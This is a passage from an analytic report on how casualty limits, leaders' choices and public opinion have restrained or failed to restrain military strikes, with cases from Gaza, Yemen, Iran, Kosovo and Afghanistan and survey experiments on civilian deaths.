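The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after October 7 and said that its forces had always used lawful means and methods. It had earlier told +972 that it assesses each target individually and does not strike when the expected civilian harm is excessive. Both replies are about the legality of the strikes and are consistent with the reported numbers. An officer authorized to risk 20 civilians can still have a legal duty to refuse a strike that would kill five for little military gain. Critics doubt that officers working through long target lists kept weighing the expected harm of each strike against its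 gain.

### A restraint or a quota

Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, defended numerical limits in Defense Daily. He argued that people who bomb from the air are too far from the population to feel what they are doing and need an outside check. He said that civilian harm falls when leaders set an NCV of one or five, and that the risk of it getting out of control rises with the limit. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued the number as a "forcing mechanism" that makes commanders discuss what they will accept before a campaign starts.

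Woods called the evidence strong, but it is hard to separate the effect of a limit from the effect of the fighting around it. The United States loosened its limit as the battle moved into the crowded streets of Mosul, where more civilians would probably have died under any limit.

David Deptula, a retired general who helped design the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, objected that a limit of zero expected civilian casualties "far exceeds the standards of international law" and gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who now advises the Dutch group PAX on protecting civilians, argued that a limit serves little purpose if the estimate is wrong. He said the Pentagon never checked its predictions against the actual deaths, and that his own estimates for Iraq in 2003 used very old census figures.

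A commander who may risk 20 civilians in a strike might treat that number as a quota to use up. Because the limit applies to each strike and not to the total, an officer could also approve 100 strikes expected to kill 15 people each, or 1,500 in all, without asking anyone. According to Kingsley and colleagues, an Israeli order in the first days of the war allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials described it as a precaution that capped the day's strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, warned that mid-ranking officers could read it as a quota they had to reach. The military dropped the daily limit two days later, which left no cap on the total.

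A limit gives planners a reason to reduce expected civilian deaths mostly when the estimate is just above it. If the limit is 30, an estimate of 32 gives them a reason to try a smaller bomb. If the estimate is 12, only the legal duty to take feasible precautions or the commander's conscience gives them a reason to lower it. A limit near zero therefore probably does restrain strikes, because it adds delay and requires a second person to agree to the deaths. A limit of 20 or 30 covers so many strikes that it works more as permission than as a restraint. The testimony suggests this, but it remains a judgment because no public data set compares estimates with the limits in force.

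### What replaced the number

The Pentagon removed the NCV from its doctrine in 2018, in a classified version of the collateral damage instruction. Its spokesman told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful" and cited lessons from the ISIS campaign. The rules for a particular operation can still reserve some strikes for senior officers, but outsiders no longer have one standard number to check a strike against.

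The next attempt at reform relied on staff, training and data. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be finished by September 2025. A December 2023 instruction, DoDI 3000.17, made the plan standing policy. Congress required the Pentagon to have such a policy and to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office for research and training.

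The new staff could not stop a strike. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the center, told the Daily Herald that the program had no part in the decision and no power of legal review. Its staff told commanders about the risks and helped them better understand who was in the area. Some acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. Advisers who know where civilians are can improve the casualty estimate, which addresses the weakness Garlasco pointed to, but the commander is still free to accept the estimate, however high it is.

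The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Slow hiring and weak oversight had already put the program behind schedule. Then two senior offices proposed major changes to it, and parts of the military stopped work on the program or cut their program staff without waiting for a decision. They ended funding for a shared data system months before its planned launch. As of April 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision.

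Hegseth consulted the commanders before cutting the civilian-protection program. According to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), in early 2025 they could choose to cut 65 percent of the staff, keep a small office in Washington, or abolish the program. Nine chose the smallest cut, and the heads of the nuclear and cyber commands asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification", which the Joint Chiefs say is behind most collateral damage incidents. It had 16 staff for this work and said it needed at least nine, but had only one by the time the United States attacked Iran in February 2026. The whole program had by then shrunk from a little under 200 people to around two dozen.

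Authority to approve strikes moved down the chain of command in the same months. CBS News reported the change in February 2025, and Hegseth confirmed it. Military Times (2025) reported that senior officers could now strike without White House approval if the government had already designated the target as terrorist. Officers had complained that the Biden White House's involvement made them too slow. An official told CBS that the looser process could weaken armed groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. Lamothe, in The Washington Post, called the change a throwback to President Trump's first term.

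Sources disagree on whether the cuts broke the law. The inspector general wrote that the department "may not comply" with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. Just Security concluded that the Pentagon was violating both the policy and the law. The department's policy chief did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance.

Some of the program may return. ProPublica reported that in April 2026 the policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding it with 70 full-time staff, and that the same commanders supported the idea. But Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation when allied governments met at NATO headquarters in September to discuss protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the effort.

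### The Yemen strikes

In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted that two American strikes in Yemen had killed 148 civilians. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) ranks their civilian tolls among the largest the United States has ever acknowledged. A strike on the Ras Isa fuel port on April 17, 2025, killed 80 people, and one on a migrant detention center near Saada on April 28 killed 68. A third strike, in the capital, Sanaa, brought the Pentagon's total for 2025 to 153 civilians dead and 243 injured. The Pentagon had counted two dead for 2024, according to Singh and Ali (2026).

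Outside counts of civilian deaths for the whole seven-week campaign are higher. Costs of War gives 208 and Airwars at least 224. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) cites the Yemen Data Project's count of at least 238. The gap may narrow, because the military was still assessing 15 other incidents in February 2026.

The Pentagon has acknowledged the deaths from these strikes but has not made public how many planners expected at either target. Those estimates matter for judging the limits, because two different failures could have produced the same toll. Planners may have expected dozens of deaths, which a commander accepted, or they may have expected few and been wrong.

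Most of the dead at the port were staff. If analysts treated the site as dual-use, they had to count the staff, and the casualty estimate was probably well above zero. But the procedure leaves out secondary explosions, and *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen* (Associated Press, 2026) describes fireballs and burning tanker trucks, so even a substantial estimate could have been much too low.

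Central Command said at the time that it wanted to cut off the Houthi movement's fuel and deprive it of revenue. Cutting off an armed force's fuel is recognizably a military advantage. Depriving it of revenue is harder to count as one under the ICRC's reading, which excludes purely economic advantages, so the legal case for accepting high civilian casualties at the port depends mostly on the fuel.

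The detention center looks more like a mistaken target. Turse cites an Amnesty International report that the strike killed and injured dozens of Ethiopian civilians and no combatants. If planners thought they were bombing fighters, their estimate of civilian casualties may have been close to zero, and even a strict NCV would have allowed the strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants both attacks investigated as possible war crimes. Investigators would need the casualty estimates, and releasing them would show more about American restraint than another count of the dead would.

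The staff cuts may have contributed to the deaths, but advisers had no veto, and nobody has shown that they would have caught either error. The *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, links the deaths to the dismantled offices. Current and former officials told Allam (*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, 2026) that the program would almost certainly have reduced the harm of the past year. The timing is consistent with that view, since one command had lost most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025.

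The same Pentagon report counted no civilian deaths in the 2025 campaign against boats that the administration says carried "narcoterrorists". Turse puts the number killed that year at more than 120 and calls them civilians. When planners class everyone aboard as a combatant, the civilian estimate is zero and a limit on civilian deaths cannot apply. The Pentagon has defined combatants more narrowly in the past. In Savage's *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, it said it would count people who provide support services to an armed group, but do not fight, as non-combatants. It also described its own standards as often much more restrictive than the law requires, and a government can relax standards of that kind without changing any law.

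### Limits that move, and targets that pass beneath them

The limits have been higher for more valuable targets. Gersten recalled an NCV of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. The limits have also risen when a government felt more threatened, as in Israel after October 7, and they have changed with administrations in Washington. So k, the weight a leader gives each expected death in the inequality from the first section, can vary within the same country. A data center protected by today's limit could lose that protection after an election or a surprise attack, long before anyone could move the building.

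A strike on a remote data center might not exceed the limit. Suppose analysts expect four casualties among the night shift. The strike would need higher approval under an NCV of zero, but not under the limits of 20 or 30 used in Gaza and Iraq. Because analysts round up, even a fraction of one expected casualty would exceed an NCV of zero. If the building is empty and nothing else is within range of the weapon, the estimate is zero, which is within every reported limit.

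In peacetime, the president would decide whether to attack a rival power's data center, whatever the casualty estimate, because such a strike would be politically sensitive. The casualty limit matters more once a war has begun and leaders have approved whole categories of target. Officers could then strike an empty building in the desert on their own authority, as one of hundreds of targets, but they would still need approval from headquarters to strike a similar building beside an apartment block.

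## How leaders have acted on expected civilian deaths

When an attack is politically sensitive, the casualty estimate goes to a president, a prime minister or a small group of senior officials. If the estimate troubles them, they can cancel the attack, delay it, change the method, or go ahead and try to hide the result from the public. Only cancelling is certain to spare the people in the estimate. A delay spares them only if fewer people are there later. A smaller weapon or a warning lowers D, the expected deaths in the inequality from the first section, so leaders who would have refused the attack may approve it. Hiding the result leaves D unchanged but lowers k, the weight on each death, because a leader who expects little bad publicity has one less reason to care.

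### Osama bin Laden, 1998–1999

On December 20, 1998, American intelligence reported that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al Qaeda, would spend the night at the governor's residence in Kandahar, Afghanistan. Al Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa that August. Ships in the Arabian Sea were ready to fire cruise missiles at bin Laden. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, later reconstructed what the president's senior advisers discussed that night.

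General Anthony Zinni, the head of Central Command, predicted that a strike would kill or wound well over 200 bystanders, and feared damage to a nearby mosque. An intelligence officer on the Joint Staff estimated about half that number and did not predict damage to the mosque. The advisers decided not to recommend the strike. A few weeks later Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, wrote that the advisers had considered the intelligence only half reliable and had feared that the strike might kill or injure about 300 people.

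Clarke's note gives rough values for D and p in the inequality. D was about 300, including the injured, and p was at most a half, because missiles could not kill bin Laden if he was somewhere else. This at least halves the expected benefit. George Tenet, the CIA director, also remembered doubts about the source and concern for the mosque. But the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit recalled Tenet telling him that several hours had passed since the last sighting, and that this had persuaded everyone that the risk of failure was too great. Later intelligence suggested that bin Laden had left before the missiles would have landed. The commission called fear of collateral damage "an important factor" in the decision. That is a fair reading, but nothing in the record shows that the advisers would have rejected a strike that was certain to kill him.

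Officials also put a fairly low value on the target. A White House staff member told the commission that officials then thought al Qaeda could cause hundreds of casualties, not thousands. The head of the bin Laden unit complained that the same people had shown no comparable concern for Muslims when they decided to bomb Iraq, in a campaign that had begun only days earlier.

In February 1999 the CIA located bin Laden near a hunting camp in the desert south of Kandahar, where missiles would put fewer bystanders at risk. The military prepared a strike, but again no order came. The camp's visitors were from the United Arab Emirates, and CIA and Pentagon officials said that policymakers feared killing an Emirati prince. Clarke considered the intelligence dubious, though the CIA's lead officer in the field considered it very reliable. Clarke also thought the strike would hit America's best counterterrorism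 ally in the Gulf. Fear of a few deaths therefore helped to stop a strike in an almost empty place because of who might die. In the inequality, most of that fear belongs in C, because it concerned the loss of an ally.

The best opportunity may have come in Kandahar that May, when CIA sources reported on bin Laden's movements for five days and nights. The commission gives no casualty estimate, and the participants disagree about why the United States did not launch missiles. CIA managers told their staff that the military doubted the intelligence and worried about collateral damage. A senior military officer said that the Pentagon had been willing to act, and that the decision depended on Tenet's view that the intelligence had a 50-50 chance of being right. Collateral damage may have been a real reason, or a convenient explanation for a decision based on doubts about the intelligence. The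 United States had also just bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, which the commission thinks may have made officials more cautious.

In June, officials discussed attacking bin Laden's facilities before he could strike. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, wrote that seven to 11 families lived at one of them, Tarnak Farms, which could mean 60 to 65 casualties. He also noted the "slight impact" on bin Laden and added, "if he responds, we're blamed". The casualties and the blame both counted against a strike that was expected to achieve little, and either alone might have been enough to rule it out.

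After the December decision, Pentagon officers planned to use the AC-130 instead, a gunship that is more precise than a salvo of cruise missiles and so carries a much lower risk of collateral damage. But the gunships needed bases and rescue aircraft nearby, which required agreements with Pakistan or other neighboring countries. Nobody proposed those agreements, and the gunships never deployed.

### Trump and the 150 deaths

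On June 20, 2019, after Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance drone, President Trump approved strikes on Iranian sites and then called them off. He said he did so ten minutes before the strikes because a general had told him that 150 people would die. He told NBC, "I didn't think it was proportionate" (Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann, 2019, *How Many People Will Be Killed?*).

Other accounts dispute much of this story. *Urged to Launch an Attack, Trump Listened to the Skeptics* (The New York Times, 2019) quotes an official as saying that the number came from Pentagon lawyers drafting worst-case scenarios. The lawyers had not allowed for the time of day, although the military planned to strike before dawn, when fewer people might be at the sites. Their figure reached Trump through the White House counsel, and neither the acting defense secretary nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs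 had cleared it.

Trump had probably heard the figure before. Small Wars Journal carried a Washington Post report that aides had briefed him earlier that day on an estimate of up to 150 casualties. According to Iran Times (2022), Mark Esper, who was about to take over the Pentagon, similarly recalls in his memoir that the Pentagon marked the options likely to cause casualties, and that Trump first approved the one likely to cause the most.

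Trump had other reasons to hold back. The television host Tucker Carlson had told him that a war would end his chances of re-election. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs warned that a strike could endanger American troops and allies. The secretary of state supported a limited strike but argued that sanctions were already working. Trump also learned that Iran's leaders were furious with the commander who had shot down the drone, which suggested that they had not ordered the shootdown.

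Even so, the expected deaths seem to have influenced the decision to cancel the strike, not just how it was explained publicly. Jack Keane, a retired general close to the White House, told The New York Times that concern about casualties was the main reason. The best evidence comes from John Bolton, the national security adviser, who wanted the strike and considered resigning over its cancellation. He had no motive to make the decision look humane, yet his memoir, quoted in The Nation's *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes*, reports that Trump said "Too many body bags" and "Not proportionate" in private. But if Trump had accepted the same casualty estimate that morning, it cannot be the only reason he changed his mind by evening.

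The case is also a weaker example of restraint over civilians than it appears. The 150 expected deaths were not limited to civilians, and many of the dead would presumably have been soldiers, since the targets included radar and missile batteries. Trump also used "proportionate" in its everyday sense, comparing the deaths with the loss of an unmanned drone rather than with the military advantage of the attack. American officials later told reporters that a cyberattack on Iranian military computers went ahead the same day.

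When Trump considered attacking Iran again in January 2026, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they worried about having too little American firepower in the region, provoking a major Iranian counterstrike, and destabilizing another Middle Eastern country. Carlson went to the Oval Office three times to argue against a war. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian site summarizing reporting by the Times, he warned of American casualties, higher energy prices and damage to relations with Arab partners. Trump replied that he had no choice, and the United States attacked in February. Someone in the government may well have estimated Iranian civilian deaths, but the risks that these officials and Carlson stressed belong in C, not kD.

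### Leaders who went ahead

In April 1999, a month into NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, planners proposed destroying the 23-story headquarters of the ruling Socialist Party in Belgrade. *Bombing by Committee* (Priest, 1999) quotes the document sent to Bill Clinton, Tony Blair and Jacques Chirac. It gave an estimate of 50 to 100 casualties among government and party employees, and another 250 among civilians in nearby apartments.

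The United States and Britain approved the target. France hesitated, mainly because the building also housed television studios and a strike might kill journalists. On April 12, aircraft were already on their way when Pentagon officials learned that reporters were inside, and the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered the planes back. The French then asked for more study, but the Americans kept pressing until they agreed. Four cruise missiles hit the building at 3:15 a.m. on April 21, when the offices would have been nearly empty but people living nearby would have been at home in bed.

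The expected deaths delayed the attack but did not prevent it. NATO had hoped the war would last two or three days and now risked losing it. The Americans argued that the building was an alternative headquarters for the regime and that Serbian television was broadcasting nationalist propaganda. According to Yugoslav reports, this attack and a second attack two days later, on the state broadcaster, together killed about ten people.

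NATO's figure of up to 350 was a worst case, as Trump's 150 seems to have been. D in the inequality is the average toll across all possible outcomes, which is usually much lower. A leader who mistakes a worst case for the expected toll will hold back more often, and a lawyer or general can influence the decision by choosing which figure to present.

In the same NATO campaign, France objected to an American plan to cut Yugoslavia's power lines, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. The Americans then offered a secret weapon that drops graphite threads on the grid and short-circuits it. It cut power to 70 percent of the country, but most of the power was back within a day. Three weeks later France agreed to heavier strikes that disabled the power system for days and disrupted water supplies, so the graphite weapon only delayed the harm. The only target France refused outright was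 a bridge in Belgrade where scores of Serbs stood as human shields.

General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, told PBS that an allied officer had many times stopped a strike when the aircraft were already in the air. Despite this caution, about 500 civilians died in 90 incidents over 78 days, according to Human Rights Watch's *Kosovo*. Many of the worst incidents that Priest lists, including attacks on a passenger train and a refugee convoy, were mistakes that no leader had approved in advance.

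Israel's leaders accepted higher tolls in Gaza. In late October 2023 an Israeli strike killed Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, and by Airwars' estimate at least 125 other people. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024) reports that, according to three officers involved in choosing targets, this was among the strikes that commanders approved knowing that each endangered more than 100 civilians. A senior officer attributed the looser rules to the leadership's belief that Israel faced an existential threat. Such a belief would raise B, the benefit of a successful strike. But five senior officers described the mood in the military with a slang phrase for attacking without restraint, which suggests that k fell as well. Either change would lead to more approvals, and the interviews are not enough to separate their effects.

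Israel attacked Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in two wars. When the air force targeted his home in Gaza in 2014, officers telephoned two neighbors and then dropped a small warning projectile on the house. The warnings allowed everyone to escape, including al-Najjar. In October 2023, a one-ton bomb hit his family's building without warning, killing him and 20 relatives. An attacker who gives a warning accepts a lower chance of killing the target in exchange for fewer expected civilian deaths. After October 7, the Israeli command made this kind of warning optional.

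### Attacks on busy news days

The best statistical evidence on how a government reacts to expected civilian deaths comes from the timing of its attacks. In *Attack when the World is not Watching?*, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018) tested whether Israel attacked Palestinians more often when other events were about to occupy the American public. They used events from the American political and sports calendars for 2001 to 2011, such as elections and inaugurations, that dominated the television news. These events were scheduled in advance, so fighting in Gaza or the West Bank could not have caused them.

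Zhuravskaya reports in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (2017) that Israel attacked on 53.2 percent of the days just before a major event, compared with 38.7 percent of other days. The attacks were also deadlier, with 1.51 times as many victims per day. The pattern was similar when the researchers instead measured the length of the top three stories about other subjects on the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news.

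The day before an event mattered because television covers an attack differently on the day it happens and the day after. Reports on both days were equally likely to give the number of victims, but the next day's reports were much more likely to include footage of funerals and interviews with relatives. If an attack took place the day before an American election, those reports would fall on election day, when the networks had little time for them.

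Several checks make coincidence unlikely. The pattern appeared only for heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians. It did not appear for targeted killings, which the Israeli military considers too urgent to postpone, or around events that nobody could have predicted. Palestinian attacks showed no such timing. In 2002, shortly before he became Israel's military chief of staff, Moshe Ya'alon described a similar practice: "We schedule helicopter operations for after dark so they cannot be photographed easily."

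Israeli planners evidently thought that civilian deaths would reduce their support in the United States, or they would have had no reason to schedule attacks for dates when fewer Americans would notice the deaths. Nothing in the results suggests that fewer Palestinians died because of this timing. Where k depends on publicity, a leader can lower it by waiting for a busy news day, without making civilians any safer.

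### Afghanistan after 2009

Commanders in Afghanistan responded to civilian deaths by tightening the rules on the use of force. One began doing so in 2008. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new head of the NATO-led force, restricted airstrikes on homes and other places likely to contain civilians. Troops under fire from a house had to consider withdrawing, if they could do so safely, before calling for an airstrike. McChrystal defended the restrictions mainly on strategic grounds, arguing that the force could lose the war despite winning each firefight if it turned the population against it.

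The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted civilian deaths each year. Its figures for pro-government forces include deaths caused by the Afghan army and police.

| Year | Caused by pro-government forces | Of these, from airstrikes | All civilian deaths in the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 552 | 2,118 |
| 2009 | 596 | 359 | 2,412 |
| 2010 | 440 | 171 | 2,777 |

Civilian deaths caused by pro-government forces fell by 388, or 47 percent, between 2008 and 2010. Deaths from airstrikes, which the new rules restricted, fell by 381 and accounted for nearly all of the decline. The decline came even though the number of American troops roughly tripled from the start of 2009 to late 2010. Civilian deaths from all causes, most of them caused by insurgents, rose by 31 percent between 2008 and 2010.

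There was no comparison group, so better surveillance or a shift to ground raids may explain some of the fall. The rules also failed at times. In September 2009 a German colonel had American jets bomb two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz after an informant said only insurgents were present, and dozens of civilians died. Still, given the size and timing of the fall, the rules probably saved hundreds of lives. They did so partly by making troops treat a house as occupied unless they knew otherwise, which guards against the false "no civilian presence" reports that Khan later found in Iraq and Syria.

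McChrystal needed local support in Afghanistan, so he gave unusually heavy weight to expected civilian deaths. The results there may therefore not apply to a state bombing a distant rival.

### Treaties and expert judgment

In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) tested whether the laws of war restrain states, using all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than countries that had not. The result was the same for democracies that had signed, and for wars in which both sides had signed. Armies killed civilians when they expected it to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

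The study is about deliberate killing, so it cannot show whether the law makes an army more careful about bystanders near a military target. Because it compares signatories with non-signatories, it would also miss any effect the law had on both groups. Treaties may also work through other countries. In the same set of wars, states killed fewer civilians when their allies and trading partners had strong ties to treaties against such killing, presumably because they expected punishment from those partners. France's influence over targets in Belgrade is consistent with this.

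A leader who wants to obey the proportionality rule still has to decide how many deaths are too many. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested how legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two, and laypeople make that judgment. They checked whether participants' answers converged, whether the answers responded to the facts that should matter, and how well participants resisted bias.

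Unlike the laypeople, the experts and officers responded well to the relevant facts, but neither group reached reasonable convergence. These two results are compatible. Suppose one officer would accept 100 civilian deaths to kill a general and 20 to kill a sergeant, while another would accept five and one. Both give the general's death more weight, and both could say in good faith that they had applied the rule, but only the first would approve a strike on the general expected to kill 50 civilians. In a real headquarters, lawyers, colleagues and preset limits may narrow the range. The experiment still suggests that the restraint a state shows depends heavily on who makes the decision, and that the law alone does not determine k.

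### Decisions that leave no record

The public knows about the bin Laden decisions because a commission questioned the officials involved after al Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people. It knows about the Iran decision because officials described it to reporters and Trump then confirmed it. Most strikes that leaders reject leave no physical evidence or witnesses, and the records stay secret.

Leaders can look less restrained than they are when the strikes they reject are reported less often than the ones they approve. Suppose leaders receive 100 proposals for strikes with high casualty estimates, reject 80 and approve 20. If reporters learn of all 20 approved strikes but only two of the rejected ones, refusals will make up about 9 percent of the 22 publicly known decisions, even though leaders refused 80 percent of the proposals.

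Other pressures distort the record in the opposite direction. A leader who cancels a strike because it might fail, or might start a war, can claim to have done so to spare civilians. Officials who passed up a chance to kill bin Laden had good reason after 2001 to stress whichever doubts looked most sensible in hindsight. Pairs of decisions about the same target under different conditions, such as the two attacks on al-Najjar, are more informative than a count of refusals, but there are very few of them.

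There is even less evidence about authoritarian governments. No inquiry with the powers of the 9/11 Commission has examined Russian, Chinese or Iranian targeting, and no estimate comparable to the one for the party headquarters in Belgrade has become public. The best general evidence is another finding by Valentino and colleagues, that a state's type of government did not explain how far it targeted civilians. This counts against the assumption that democracies are always gentler, though it again concerns deliberate killing.

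Some cases suggest that expected civilian deaths restrain leaders, and others suggest that they do not. In March 2022 Russian aircraft bombed a theater in Mariupol, Ukraine, where hundreds of people were sheltering and someone had painted the Russian word for "children" outside in letters large enough to read from the air. If the commanders had seen the word, they attacked despite expecting a high toll. In the 2019 drone incident, by contrast, an Iranian general claimed that his forces could have shot down an American patrol plane with 35 people aboard but chose the unmanned drone instead. The claim was self-serving and the 35 were military crew, so it is weak evidence of concern for civilians. But the restraint he described is what one would expect from a government that feared how the United States would respond to 35 deaths, and autocrats have as much reason as elected leaders to fear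 retaliation.

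## How public support changes with the number of civilian deaths

Voters can restrain an elected leader only if they object to the deaths of foreign civilians and the leader cares about their objection. Political scientists have measured the objection far more carefully than its influence on leaders. They mainly use survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different versions of a story. If some people read that an air strike will kill 50 civilians and others read the same story with 500, a clear gap in support for the strike must come from the number.

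### Fifty deaths or fifty thousand

In *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action*, Johns and Davies (2019) report four of these experiments, which they ran in early 2010, two of them in both the United States and Britain. The American respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, while the British respondents came from one that people choose to join, which makes the British sample somewhat less reliable.

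In one experiment, about 2,050 Americans and 2,620 Britons read that their government was considering air strikes on Iran's Bushehr nuclear facility, which was in a populated area. A fictional expert estimated that the strikes would kill around 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 people and would delay Iran's nuclear weapons program by either one year or ten. Respondents rated their support for the strikes from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly support).

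| Change in the story | Effect on support, US | Effect on support, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 500 deaths instead of 50 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| 5,000 deaths instead of 50 | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| 50,000 deaths instead of 50 | −0.36 | −0.52 |
| Ten-year delay instead of one-year | +0.17 | +0.27 |

All of these effects are statistically significant but small. Average support would fall by 0.24 points if 24 of every 100 people moved one point down the scale and the rest did not move. A thousandfold increase in civilian deaths lowered support by only 6 percent of the scale's length in the United States and 9 percent in Britain.

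The decline was also uneven. Among Americans, raising the toll from 50 to 500 lowered support by 0.24 points, but raising it from 500 to 5,000 lowered support by only another 0.03. Each additional death between 50 and 500 therefore lowered support about 80 times as much as each additional death between 500 and 5,000. In Britain, the ratio was about 22. Both ratios are rough because the estimates have standard errors of about 0.1, but people seem to respond more to the order of magnitude than to the exact count. Johns and Davies tentatively suggest that respondents sort tolls into three levels: acceptably low, medium and unacceptably high.

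The inequality in the first section gives every expected death the same weight, k. When that weight reflects voters' reactions, these results suggest that it shrinks as the toll rises. A leader who worried only about opinion polls would gain little by cutting an expected toll from 5,000 to 500, and more by cutting it from 500 to 50.

Respondents also cared about what the strikes would achieve. Among Americans, 450 extra deaths affected support more than nine extra years of delay to the Iranian program. Among Britons, the nine years had slightly more effect than 450 extra deaths and about as much as 4,950. The objection to deaths was about as strong with a ten-year delay as with a one-year delay, which fits the inequality, where benefits and deaths are separate terms. Johns and Davies conclude that people who react against civilian casualties "cannot easily be assuaged".

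The description of the victims affected support less than the number of deaths did. Some versions of the story replaced "civilian casualties" with "ordinary Iranians dying", and in Britain others used "innocent people dying", with or without the words "many of them women and children". None of these phrases had a significant effect on average. In Britain, support fell slightly faster as the death toll rose when the story called the victims ordinary people, but this pattern was weak and did not appear in the American data.

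In another experiment, people read a story in which an unnamed country was secretly developing nuclear weapons to use against its neighbors, and the American or British government wanted to bomb the factories involved. In one version an expert predicted 100 civilian deaths, in another 3,000, and a third version gave no prediction. Among Americans, support for the strikes was 0.16 points lower with 100 predicted deaths than with no prediction, a difference of borderline significance, and 0.27 points lower with 3,000. Among the British, it was 0.06 points lower with 100 deaths, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.22 points lower with 3,000.

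The country's religion also varied between versions of the story. Americans gave 0.39 points more support to bombing a mainly Muslim country than a mainly Christian one, a larger difference than 3,000 deaths made. The deaths lowered support by about the same amount in both cases.

### Between a few deaths and none

Neither experiment measures public support for an attack expected to kill no civilians. The lowest death toll in the Iran story was 50. In the factory story, the comparison group read nothing about deaths, but some of them may have assumed that bombing factories would kill people. If many Britons assumed a toll of around 100, that would explain why stating it hardly changed their answers.

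Johns and Davies ran two further experiments, only in Britain, with smaller death tolls. In one, about 1,900 people read a mock newspaper report of a British air strike in the Middle East that killed either 10 or 100 civilians. Those who read about 100 deaths rated the strike 0.33 points less justifiable, but they did not feel significantly more uncomfortable about it. The report also told the story of one victim, who was a man, a woman or a two-year-old boy, and sometimes included a photograph. These details had some effect on readers' discomfort and almost none on how justifiable they found the strike.

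In the other experiment, 2,605 people read about a possible intervention by British troops. Each person saw one of ten estimated death tolls, from five to 5,000, for one of two kinds of victim. When the dead were foreign civilians, support began to fall only above about 100 deaths, and then fell slowly. This seems to conflict with the newspaper experiment, where the difference between 10 and 100 deaths did matter. But that experiment was about a strike that had already happened, while this one was about a future intervention. Also, only about 130 people saw each figure for civilian deaths, so a small decline in support below 100 could have gone unnoticed.

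*Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh 2015) is the best source on support for strikes expected to kill no civilians at all. It reports two experiments, one of which Walsh appears to have described in a 2012 blog post. In the experiment described in the post, 1,248 Americans recruited online read a news story about planned strikes on terrorist training camps in Yemen. In the basic version, drones would carry out the strikes, which would probably succeed, with no American or civilian deaths. Other versions changed one of these facts, and respondents rated their support on a four-point scale.

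Support was highest in the basic version. It fell most when the story said the strike would kill civilians, and less when the strike was likely to fail or when a raid would cause about 25 American military casualties. Walsh called this "a real surprise". The result suggests that going from no civilian deaths to some has a large effect on public opinion, at least compared with other things people care about in a strike.

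Walsh's result is weaker evidence than the size of the effect implies. The respondents were volunteers, and the story they read did not give the number of civilians who would die, so some may have pictured two deaths and others two hundred. Johns and Davies suspect that the word "innocent" in the story also accounts for part of the effect, although similar wording made no difference in their own experiments.

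Walsh explains this result by arguing that people expect precise weapons to spare civilians and so are less forgiving when civilians die. If that is right, more precise weapons increase the political damage from each civilian death even as they reduce the number of deaths.

Later work on drones has not filled the gap. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) asked 1,000 Americans to imagine being the secretary of defense and to choose between pairs of proposed attacks. The attacks varied at random in six ways, including the weapon, the target, the chance of success and the likelihood of civilian casualties. Each person compared five pairs, giving the researchers 10,000 rated attacks from which they could separate the effect of each feature. People were less likely to choose an attack with a moderate or high likelihood of civilian casualties than one with a low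 likelihood. But "low" was the lowest level, so no attack was presented as having no likelihood of civilian casualties. An experiment described in OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force, American public and ethics of war* does include an option that kills no civilians, but that option also puts more American soldiers in danger.

None of these experiments shows whether voters would treat four deaths more like zero or more like 50. This gap matters for strikes on a single building, such as a remote data center, which might kill only a few staff.

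### When an ally's civilians are dying

In all these experiments, the respondents' own country kills the civilians. When someone else does, reports of civilian deaths can increase support for getting involved. Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin (2024) tested this in *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement*, using four experiments, three of them about the war in Ukraine, and one survey that followed the same Americans over time.

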